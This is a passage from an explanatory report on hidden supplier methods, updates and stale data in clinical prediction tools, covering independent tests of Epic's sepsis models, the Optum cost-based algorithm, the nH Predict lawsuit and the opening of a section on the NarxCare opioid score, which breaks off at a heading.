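To find out why the score doubled, the hospital must first ask the supplier. If the supplier keeps its method secret, the hospital cannot learn which facts went into the 0.8 or how much each one counted. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tools, in which one system's output increasingly serves as another's input. They note that a result is hard to trace to a single source because different inputs can produce the same output. The hospital cannot work backward from a score of 0.8, which might come from missed refills, a recent stay in a nursing home or a change of address.

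A supplier may explain its method in full and still be working from bad records. The table shows what the hospital's formula gives for the same patient when one thing goes wrong.

| What happens | L | S | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works, under the March method | 1 | 0.4 | 31% |
| The score does not arrive, and the software enters 0 | 1 | 0 | 12% |
| The score does not arrive, and the software enters the average | 1 | 0.3 | 25% |
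| The laboratory result is late, and the software assumes it is normal | 0 | 0.4 | 14% |
| The supplier matches the patient to another woman's claims | 1 | 0.9 | 67% |
| The supplier revises its method | 1 | 0.8 | 60% |

Any of these risks could belong to a real patient, so none would look odd on a screen. A cruder mistake, such as the supplier sending 40 instead of 0.4, would be easier to catch because almost every patient would have a risk of 100%.

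Late results are especially easy to overlook because developers seldom encounter them when training a model. As *COVID-19 Mortality Prediction From Deep Learning* explains, researchers usually arrange past data by when staff took the sample. In live use, the result arrives later, sometimes by a day or two. The hospital then has to delay the prediction or run the model without the result, which biases the prediction.

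The supplier, or someone further up the chain, may also change how a record is coded. Two hospitals that both use LOINC, a standard set of laboratory test codes, may give equivalent tests different codes, and staff may report or label units differently even within one data set. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes that an analyst may then think patients have changed when the model is receiving a different variable under the same name. According to *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data*, a regulator's rule change can also make drug or procedure records appear in a database, or vanish from it, from one day to the next.

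Some changes happen before the data reach a supplier. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet that staff use to fill in patient records. An update adds AI-enhanced predictive text to the keyboard, and a user accustomed to the old keyboard may not notice immediately. A model that uses those records would then process text that another model had helped to write.

Contracts may stop a hospital from tracing a score back to its evidence. A license can forbid the hospital to probe the score or show its documentation to an outside statistician, and the supplier's own agreements may forbid it to name the insurers that sold it the claims data. Outsiders cannot easily find out how common such terms are. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organizations, but they acknowledge that such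 documents omit private deals. They also started from 36 developers of large general-purpose models, so their map could easily miss a small firm that sells readmission scores.

### Update opacity

The philosopher Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that updates create their own kind of opacity. Update opacity occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ordinary opacity concerns a single version, so a clinician can face it on the first day she uses a system, whereas update opacity is worst for clinicians who already know a system well.

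Hatherley starts from the fact that models get worse as patients, equipment and record systems drift away from the training data. Experts therefore recommend regular updates. But training is very sensitive to its data, and even reordering the same data can produce a noticeably different model. An update that improves average accuracy may change the output for patients unaffected by the problem it fixed. Two patients who are alike in every relevant respect may get different diagnoses a month apart, or on the same day at two hospitals if each hospital updates its own copy on local data.

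Clinicians learn from experience when to trust a system and when to ignore it, and an update can make those lessons outdated. The nurse in the example may have learned that patients above 50% nearly always need a home visit. After April that is no longer true, and she has no reason to suspect the change. Hatherley cites a 2019 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and AI, which then recovered as people adjusted. Bansal's participants did an artificial task, so the experiment does not show how large the drop would be on a hospital ward or how long it would last.

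The newest version may also be wrong about a patient whom the old one got right. A clinician who remembers the earlier output has to choose between the two versions, and Hatherley suggests that she may defer to the new one because she is exhausted or assumes that newer means better. Post hoc explanations do not help her choose, because they describe only the current version.

One objection is that colleagues also change their minds without announcing it, and committees revise treatment guidelines for reasons that many doctors never read. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed, that people's judgments are less sensitive to small changes in what they have learned, and that one piece of software can affect far more decisions. He concedes that opaque updates cause trouble anywhere, citing doctors' confusion when advice on protective equipment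 kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison with guidelines arguably counts against software suppliers, because a revised score may lack the date and list of changes that a revised guideline normally carries.

Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice until better remedies exist, partly because they could eliminate update opacity. The readmission formula shows that they do so only if the hospital can also follow how others produce its inputs. The hospital's formula is fully interpretable and has not changed, but it passed the effect of an update in the supplier's model on to the nurse.

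Simple models can also behave unexpectedly after updates. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated adding data to clinical models at two US academic centers, where laboratory results were the addition that mattered. Most of the updated models were linear, like the formula above, and some caught fewer patients than before. Boosted trees also lost alerts, though they accounted for little of the extra re-ranking of patients. The lost alerts came from past records, so the study did not show that any patient was harmed.

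### Documented cases

Few published cases include numbers. The clearest ones concern diagnosis codes and laboratory tests, and it is hard to find one in which a supplier's revision of a purchased score changed a clinical output.

The largest effect comes from a change in diagnosis codes. On October 1, 2015, US health care moved from the ICD-9 codes to the more numerous ICD-10 codes. The code for heart failure, for instance, changed from 428 to I50. A model with a weight on the old code would treat a patient with the new one as if she did not have heart failure. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) measured the decline in performance of models built from the published input lists of two commercial sepsis tools, Epic's and Dascena's. Over time, the area under the curve fell by 0.08 to 0.20 for models with Epic's inputs and by 0.02 to 0.05 for those with Dascena's. Retraining the Epic-style models without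 the diagnosis codes reduced the fall by 0.15.

Neither company's actual product was tested, because neither is public. A hospital that retrained its model after the switch would have avoided some of the loss. Still, a fall of 0.20 could erase most of a useful model's advantage over chance. The government announced the code change years in advance, but a commercial supplier does not have to give such notice.

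Laboratories also change their tests. A hospital was running an early warning system called CHARTwatch in silent mode, with its outputs hidden from clinicians, when the laboratory introduced a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. *From compute to care* reports that the developers had to rescale the new values before the model could use them, but does not give the error that the unscaled values would have caused. During the silent period, the team also found faulty database connections, and it dropped medications and nurses' notes from the inputs without affecting performance.

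The best evidence from a working ward comes from the University Hospital of Bern. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every prediction that a system called BEACON made for 212 intensive care patients. BEACON recalculates the risk of circulatory or respiratory failure every five minutes. One of its inputs is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Among patients whose circulation would fail within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

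These patients were about to deteriorate, and a doctor could have taken the falling score as good news. Noori and colleagues conclude that the model was partly using recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. But they compared different moments in different patients, and doctors probably repeat the test less often in those who look stable, so old data may not account for the entire drop. The laboratory belonged to the hospital, not a third party, but the same problem could occur if an outside laboratory's results stopped arriving.

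BEACON's developers foresaw the risk, tested for it on past data and found only a minor effect. But the test excluded times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when data go stale. BEACON's outputs may also affect its later inputs. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of its alarms, compared with 60% of otherwise similar periods without an alarm. The doctors may have been responding to the alarm or to the same signs of illness that triggered it.

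*Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes a model for chronic lymphocytic leukemia that uses 84 variables from up to seven years of records. When the Danish team connected it to live records and checked it on 1,480 patients, key variables were missing far more often than expected. The developers had designed the model to handle missing data and to show how confident it was in each prediction, and they credit this with keeping the predictions trustworthy. *Bayes Watch* (2023) reports that data scientists running a palliative care model in the United States found that a fault in the data pipeline had sharply increased the missing values for some variables.

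Scanners raise a similar problem because image models depend on another company's equipment. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared one algorithm's results on images from three types of breast scanner. Setting a separate cut-off for each scanner reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's screening system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the incoming images differed enough from earlier ones to require a new cut-off. Researchers in both studies were looking for the problem, but a hospital with a busy screening service may not check for it.

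### Vendors who cannot answer

A hospital that notices a change can ask its vendor about it, but the vendor may not know the answer. The best evidence on this comes from local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies, asks AI vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open questions about their data, testing and governance. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

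Vendors explained clearly what their products were for, but most said little about how they had made or tested them. Of the 39 FactSheets, 22 received the lowest of three ratings for training data because they gave little or no relevant information. One vendor stated only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy.

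Some vendors withheld information because they feared that competitors would obtain it through public records requests, and one described its methods as "our edge". Others had built their products on large models from companies such as OpenAI, and told the researchers that they had no access to those models' training data, licensing arrangements or inner workings. Several suggested that the form should let them tick the name of the model they used.

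These vendors sold products such as chatbots for residents and tools for reviewing building permits, and none of their buyers was a hospital. The FactSheets were also voluntary and mostly public. A hospital can sign a confidentiality agreement, which should make a vendor less afraid of its competitors, so the findings on secrecy may not apply well to hospitals. The findings on ignorance probably do apply, because even under such an agreement a vendor cannot share information that its own supplier withholds. A firm that built its readmission score from claims should at least know its own formula, but one that uses a hosted language model to read patients' notes may know little more about that model than the hospital does.

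### Records that would have revealed the change

With better records, the hospital could have seen that the patient's score rose because the supplier had changed its method. Most proposals for such records come from software engineering, and some require more of the supplier than others.

A provenance record would accompany the score. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes data in terms of entities (the 0.8), activities (the calculation that produced it) and agents (the company that ran it). A full record would have listed the claims behind the score and the version of the method, so a hospital analyst comparing March with April could have seen that the method had changed while the claims stayed the same. It might also have revealed that some of the claims belonged to another woman. But PROV only provides a format, so a supplier could enter "proprietary calculation" as the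 activity and still comply. Even a complete record cannot show that the original facts were correct. If a pharmacy made a typing error, the record would trace the entry to the pharmacy without showing that it was wrong.

A bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. Sheh and Geappen describe how the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now include fields for machine-learned models, including their training data, licenses and origin. With such a list, the hospital would have known from the start that its formula relied on another company's model, and a revised list in April would have shown a new version number. To learn what was in that version, the hospital would need the supplier's own bill of materials, and then those of the supplier's suppliers.

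Current bills of materials also include little about live data. A US government effort to extend them to AI concentrates on the model and its training data. A British project, TAIBOM, aims to cover everything from training data to results but has so far considered only a single neural network. Neither would provide much information about one patient's score. An Australian government standard comes closer because it covers the flow of data through the whole system, including after training.

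A version notice is the easiest of these remedies to provide and would have helped most in the example. Hatherley proposes "update cards" that describe what has changed in a model's accuracy, training population, limitations and biases. If the supplier had written in March that scores would roughly double on April 1, the hospital could have reduced the weight on S from 3 to 1.5 without knowing how the score worked, and the patient's risk would have stayed at 31%.

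That correction works only if the supplier doubles every score. If the new version raises some scores, lowers others and predicts better overall, a single new weight won't undo the change, and the hospital may not want to undo it. The hospital would have to run both versions side by side for a while and then refit the formula. Hatherley warns that developers often neglect their documentation, that notices become impractical if a model changes every other day, and that busy clinicians may not take in another document. The last problem is easy to solve by sending the notice to the staff who maintain the formula.

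A notice could include a compatibility score, which Bansal and colleagues define as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right for 80 of 100 patients and the new one is right for 85, including 72 of the original 80. Accuracy has risen by five points, but compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. Eight patients who used to get a correct result now get a wrong one. Developers can raise compatibility, usually by giving up some of the gain in accuracy. They also need to know which answers were right, and Hatherley notes that sepsis has no universally agreed definition or test.

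A hospital can keep a log of outputs without the supplier's help. Noori and colleagues propose a standard called MedLog, which creates a record each time a model runs. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and other technical details, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, any intermediate results, the output, the eventual outcome and feedback from users. In the example, the hospital's log would have shown L = 1 and the same formula in both months, while S rose from 0.4 to 0.8. If S had risen overnight for hundreds of patients, an analyst would have known within minutes to call the supplier, but the log would not have shown why S rose.

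A hospital can use logs to find faults in a proprietary tool even if nobody outside the company can inspect it. Staff at Mount Sinai in New York logged 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model that estimates whether a patient will miss an appointment. The model's predicted risk was 10.2 percentage points higher for bookings that had been changed than for other bookings, but patients with changed bookings missed their appointments only 3.8 points more often. The hospital could correct for this error without knowing the model's weights.

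Logs take up storage and contain sensitive information about patients and staff, and an attacker might use them to copy a model or find out whose data trained it. To save space, the Bern team stored pointers to values in the hospital's database instead of the values. The original inputs can then be recovered only if nobody overwrites them, which a supplier might do when correcting old records. With language models, even a complete record of the inputs may not be enough to reproduce an output. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered the same questions about the same patients several times. Its answers agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 90% of the time on whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital.

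Someone also has to check the logs, using a measure that can detect the error. If the supplier had doubled every score, patients with the same laboratory result would have stayed in the same order. The area under the curve measures only order, so it would hardly have changed, even with the percentages badly wrong. *Validation is not enough* (2026) found this pattern in deployed hospital systems and calls it silent calibration failure. Comparing predicted with actual rates would reveal it, but only once the outcomes are known. That typically took one to three days for transfers to intensive care and three to 14 days for sepsis. For readmission within 30 days, it takes a month.

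*Bayes Watch* treats a marked shift in a model's inputs as an early sign of trouble, since it may take weeks or months to collect enough outcomes to judge by. The average of S would have jumped from 0.3 to 0.6 on the first day. But a shift does not always mean that something is wrong. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports differences between historical and live data once the model was running, even though the two had been carefully matched. Monitoring would also miss a change that affected only a few patients, or one that raised as many scores as it lowered. And it would not show whether the supplier's new method was better than the old one, which depends on how many of the patients it flagged came back.

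## Independent tests of proprietary tools used in hospitals and insurance

Several research groups have tested proprietary tools by comparing past scores with patients' outcomes, without seeing the formulas. They have tested Epic's sepsis model most thoroughly.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis prediction model, a logistic regression built on about 405,000 patient encounters, in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and they checked those scores against which patients developed sepsis. They set the alarm at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

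| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

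Much of that gap came from different definitions. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed that way learns to predict which cases doctors will recognize as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

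Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The company said the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

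The point about the cut-off does not explain the area under the curve of 0.63, because that measure covers every possible cut-off. A higher cut-off would also have made the model miss even more cases. Treating the 183 flagged patients whose antibiotics came late sooner would have been a real benefit, but staff would have had to respond to 6,971 flagged patients to reach them, or 38 for each of the 183. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, since the study could not show how a tuned model would have performed.

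Epic also said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company as saying accuracy figures and information on training were on a website for customers. Michigan Medicine was a customer, but patients and researchers elsewhere could not log in to the website.

A later Michigan study tested the model only on scores from before treatment began. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that these scores did not separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The model may have been relying on doctors' own suspicions, since its inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. The researchers could measure the loss of accuracy from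 outside but could only suggest its cause.

Some evidence favors the model. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, describes a randomized trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, in which Epic's warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. The warnings went to pharmacists as well as to the clinicians treating the patient, so the trial tested the alert together with the staff's response, whereas the Michigan studies tested the score alone. Even a mediocre score may help patients if it brings a pharmacist to the bedside sooner.

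### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the published criticism cannot have prompted the revision. The new version uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of failing organs.

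Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers chose a cut-off at each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

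| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients in the analysis who had sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic's new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Epic's figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, are much closer to the independent results than its figures for the old version were.

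Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all cases. An alert system that catches 60% of the rest therefore catches about 42% of the total.

The definition of sepsis may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. Under Sepsis-3, a suspected infection means someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Clinicians at all four sites could see the alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs, that patient counted as a correct prediction, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treated did not count at all. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

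Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hid the model's scores from clinicians to avoid the influence of alerts. They ran a locally trained copy of the new version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and scored 198,494 encounters in 2024. The same scores gave an area under the curve of 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, and 0.85 with one the CDC uses for surveillance. At the best-balanced cut-off for Sepsis-3, the model detected 82% of cases and flagged about one encounter in five, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis. No cut-off brought the positive predictive value above 50%.

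Dutta and colleagues also repeated the 2024 Michigan test, in which the old version's area under the curve had dropped from 0.62 to 0.47. The new version did nearly as well when they kept only scores from before a doctor ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, its area under the curve for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that the model lost no significant accuracy before clinicians recognized sepsis, which seems too generous given the lactate result. In the four-system study, the corresponding loss was only 0.01 to 0.03.

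A third test is less favorable. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, which had not tuned the model to its own patients. As most studies do, they first judged each hospitalization by its highest score, counting only the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for every true one.

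They then checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method does not penalize an alarm that sounds two days too early in a patient who later develops sepsis. Short stays also improve its results, because half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours and had little time to set off a false alarm.

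The second method comes closer to what a nurse experiences, but 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged individual scores over 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over eight. Both studies used tuned models and calculated the result differently. The studies also disagree about silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first, a common remedy for too many alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend it but note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. At Tufts, simulated silencing reduced the area under the curve to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later true ones.

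None of the three studies measured whether the new version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found one study that suggested the old version might save lives. Odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alert, but the study compared patients before and after the introduction and identified them by billing codes. If staff watching for sepsis record more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases falls even when no additional patient survives.

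Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

Epic has also begun to train general-purpose models on Cosmos, a database of records pooled from the health systems that use its software. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler and colleagues, 2025) describes models that treat a patient's diagnoses, tests and prescriptions as a sequence and simulate how it might continue. They estimate the risk of an event from the share of simulations in which it occurs. The models were trained on records from 118 million patients and, across 78 tasks, generally matched or beat models built for a single purpose. Epic staff led the study and took the test patients from the same database, so it is not an independent test.

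### An algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals and insurers run care-management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Many use commercial software to choose those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used records from a large academic hospital to examine one widely used product. They had risk scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

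"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared Black and White patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

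The algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, and its users treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a test of how well the product predicted cost would not have revealed the problem.

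The maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients, and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on an experimental version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The experiment did not establish which version customers went on to use.

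Journalists identified the maker, unnamed in the paper, as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Optum said that the model predicted cost well, as designed, and that it was only one of several things a provider should consider when choosing patients. New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the product unless it could show that the product did not discriminate.

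### nH Predict and coverage for nursing care

UnitedHealth also owns naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. This software projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a skilled nursing facility. The patients are in Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the coverage that the US government offers to people over 65. No outside group has published a comparison of nH Predict's projections with what happened to patients, and most of what is publicly known about the tool comes from a lawsuit.

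The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that the tool overrides physicians' decisions and led UnitedHealth to end coverage too early, so families had to pay for care themselves, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

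The complaint also puts the tool's error rate at 90%, on the ground that about nine in ten appealed denials are reversed. That inference is weak because, by the complaint's own estimate, only about 0.2% of members appeal, and they probably have stronger cases than those who do not.

UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only as a guide. It told the court that the plaintiffs' document requests rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions. It also provided sworn evidence that naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, and the court accepted this when it limited the document search.

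In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents state that physicians and clinical staff make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The answer would not show whether the projections were accurate, because a physician could sign every denial and still be relying on a bad projection.

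The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment. The company must also produce records of its internal AI review board, of government investigations into its use of AI for these claims, and of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. It does not have to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the tool, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim.

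According to a 2024 US Senate committee staff report cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but the insurer brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the software, so the increase cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone.

UnitedHealth had until April 29 to deliver tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). In its *Scheduling Order* (2026), entered on September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. At that point the court had not ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions or whether the families could sue on behalf of other members.

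### What an outside audit needs

The Michigan team's hospital held both the scores and the patients' outcomes, so the team could test Epic's formula even though Epic had not published it. The hospital's license must also let researchers run such a test and publish the results. Researchers without a vendor's cooperation may have to rebuild the tool from public information, as one group tried to do with the opioid score NarxCare.

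Obermeyer and colleagues could also identify the cause of the error without the algorithm's formula, because they knew what it had been built to predict. For the old sepsis model, researchers could see from the input list that including antibiotics was a likely cause, but to confirm this they would have had to retrain the model without them, and only Epic could do that with the original data. A vendor can therefore make audits far more useful by disclosing the target and the inputs, even if it keeps the weights secret.

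An audit has to compare a tool's predictions with an outcome the tool does not influence, which would be a serious obstacle for nH Predict. If the software projects 17 days in a nursing facility for a patient who needs 25, the insurer stops paying on day 17, and the family cannot afford to continue, the patient goes home that day and the prediction looks perfect in the records. Under a goal like the one STAT reported, actual stays would match the projections whether or not the projections were right. An auditor would need to measure a different outcome, such as falls at home or returns to hospital within a month.

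### Local validation and its costs

Hospitals using the revised sepsis model cannot simply copy each other's cut-off scores. A cut-off of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but catching the same share at Michigan required a cut-off of 14. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's cut-off.

Sepsis was more than three times as common at Oregon as at MetroHealth, so Oregon's alarms were right more often even though MetroHealth had the higher area under the curve. Wong and colleagues think the model works best on sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, which treats more complex patients. An earlier study of the old version covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital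 factors*, the researchers think such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

Results can also change over time at a single hospital. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* reports that alerts rose at the start of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%. The researchers did not test whether the extra alerts were correct.

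Local tuning improves the model's fit, but it also means that each hospital runs a slightly different version. A test at Emory therefore evaluates only Emory's version. To replace explanation, proof of accuracy would have to cover the version the clinician is using.

Most of the cost of local validation is staff time. At Mass General Brigham, the team matched each of the model's inputs to the hospital's own records, trained the model on about 250,000 encounters and ran it silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, for five and a half months. They also wrote database queries for three definitions of sepsis and checked them against 35 patients' charts. A silent trial may be impractical for hospitals that already depend on an older tool. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their sites needed working alerts.

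Small hospitals have the added problem that they see too few cases to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them, or about 50 each. If a tool catches 30 of 50 cases, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A hospital of that size would need almost two years to collect 200 cases, and the margin of error would still be about seven percentage points either way. Hospitals could shorten the wait by combining their results. The four systems in Wong and colleagues' study each ran the same analysis and shared only their findings, not patient data. Small hospitals could do the same if they all used one version of the model and left it unchanged until the count was complete.

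## The case of NarxCare, an opioid risk score built on pharmacy records

NarxCare turns a patient's history of controlled-drug prescriptions into scores that doctors and pharmacists can see when deciding whether to prescribe or dispense an opioid painkiller. The software is made by Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss Health, and uses data that pharmacies report to state databases. Clinicians can look up the prescriptions behind a score, but the company has not published everything they would need to recalculate it.

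### From the pharmacy to the state database

Pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense to a state prescription drug monitoring program, or PDMP. In *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), law professor Jennifer Oliva lists what every state collects: the drug, the quantity, the number of days it should last, the date, identifiers for the prescriber and pharmacy, and the patient's name, address and date of birth. The list does not include a diagnosis, so a patient with cancer pain and one who sells her tablets can have identical prescription histories.

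States originally set up these programs to help officials enforce drug laws. New York created the first in 1914, and 27 states added one between 2000 and 2010, when the Department of Justice and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) were funding them. Clinicians now consult them routinely. Medscape's *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025) cites American Medical Association figures showing that queries by clinicians, pharmacists and other authorized users rose from 61.5 million in 2014 to 1.4 billion in 2023.

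A long list of prescriptions takes time to read, and the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy developed NARxCHECK to summarize it as a score. Bamboo Health acquired the program in 2014 and built NarxCare from it.

Published counts of the states that use NarxCare range from about 20 to more than 40, mainly because writers count two different products. Bamboo Health runs PDMP technology in about 40 states, and more than 20 of those also use the NarxCare platform, according to *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes*. Oliva's figure of 43 is the number of PDMPs the company serves, out of 54 in the states and territories. The company says hundreds of health care facilities and five of the six largest pharmacy retailers also use NarxCare, according to LAist's *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, a KFF Health News report.

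### What the prescriber sees

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), a manual on the website of Idaho's licensing agency, describes the NarxCare screen. The patient's name, date of birth and address appear at the top, above three Narx Scores, for narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants, and a separate Overdose Risk Score. All four scores run from 000 to 999. Warnings appear beside them, for instance that the patient has had more than five prescribers of controlled drugs within a year. Further down, a graph shows each prescription as a colored bar, and tables list the prescriptions, prescribers and pharmacies. State officials choose which of these panels appear.

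A hospital's record system can also display the scores without the rest of the NarxCare report. Bamboo Health notes that many systems put the Narx Scores in the patient header or alongside the vital signs, and it encourages clinicians to look at them early in the visit. A doctor may therefore see "632" next to a patient's blood pressure before asking about the patient's pain, and has to open another screen to find out what the number refers to.

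### How the software computes a Narx Score

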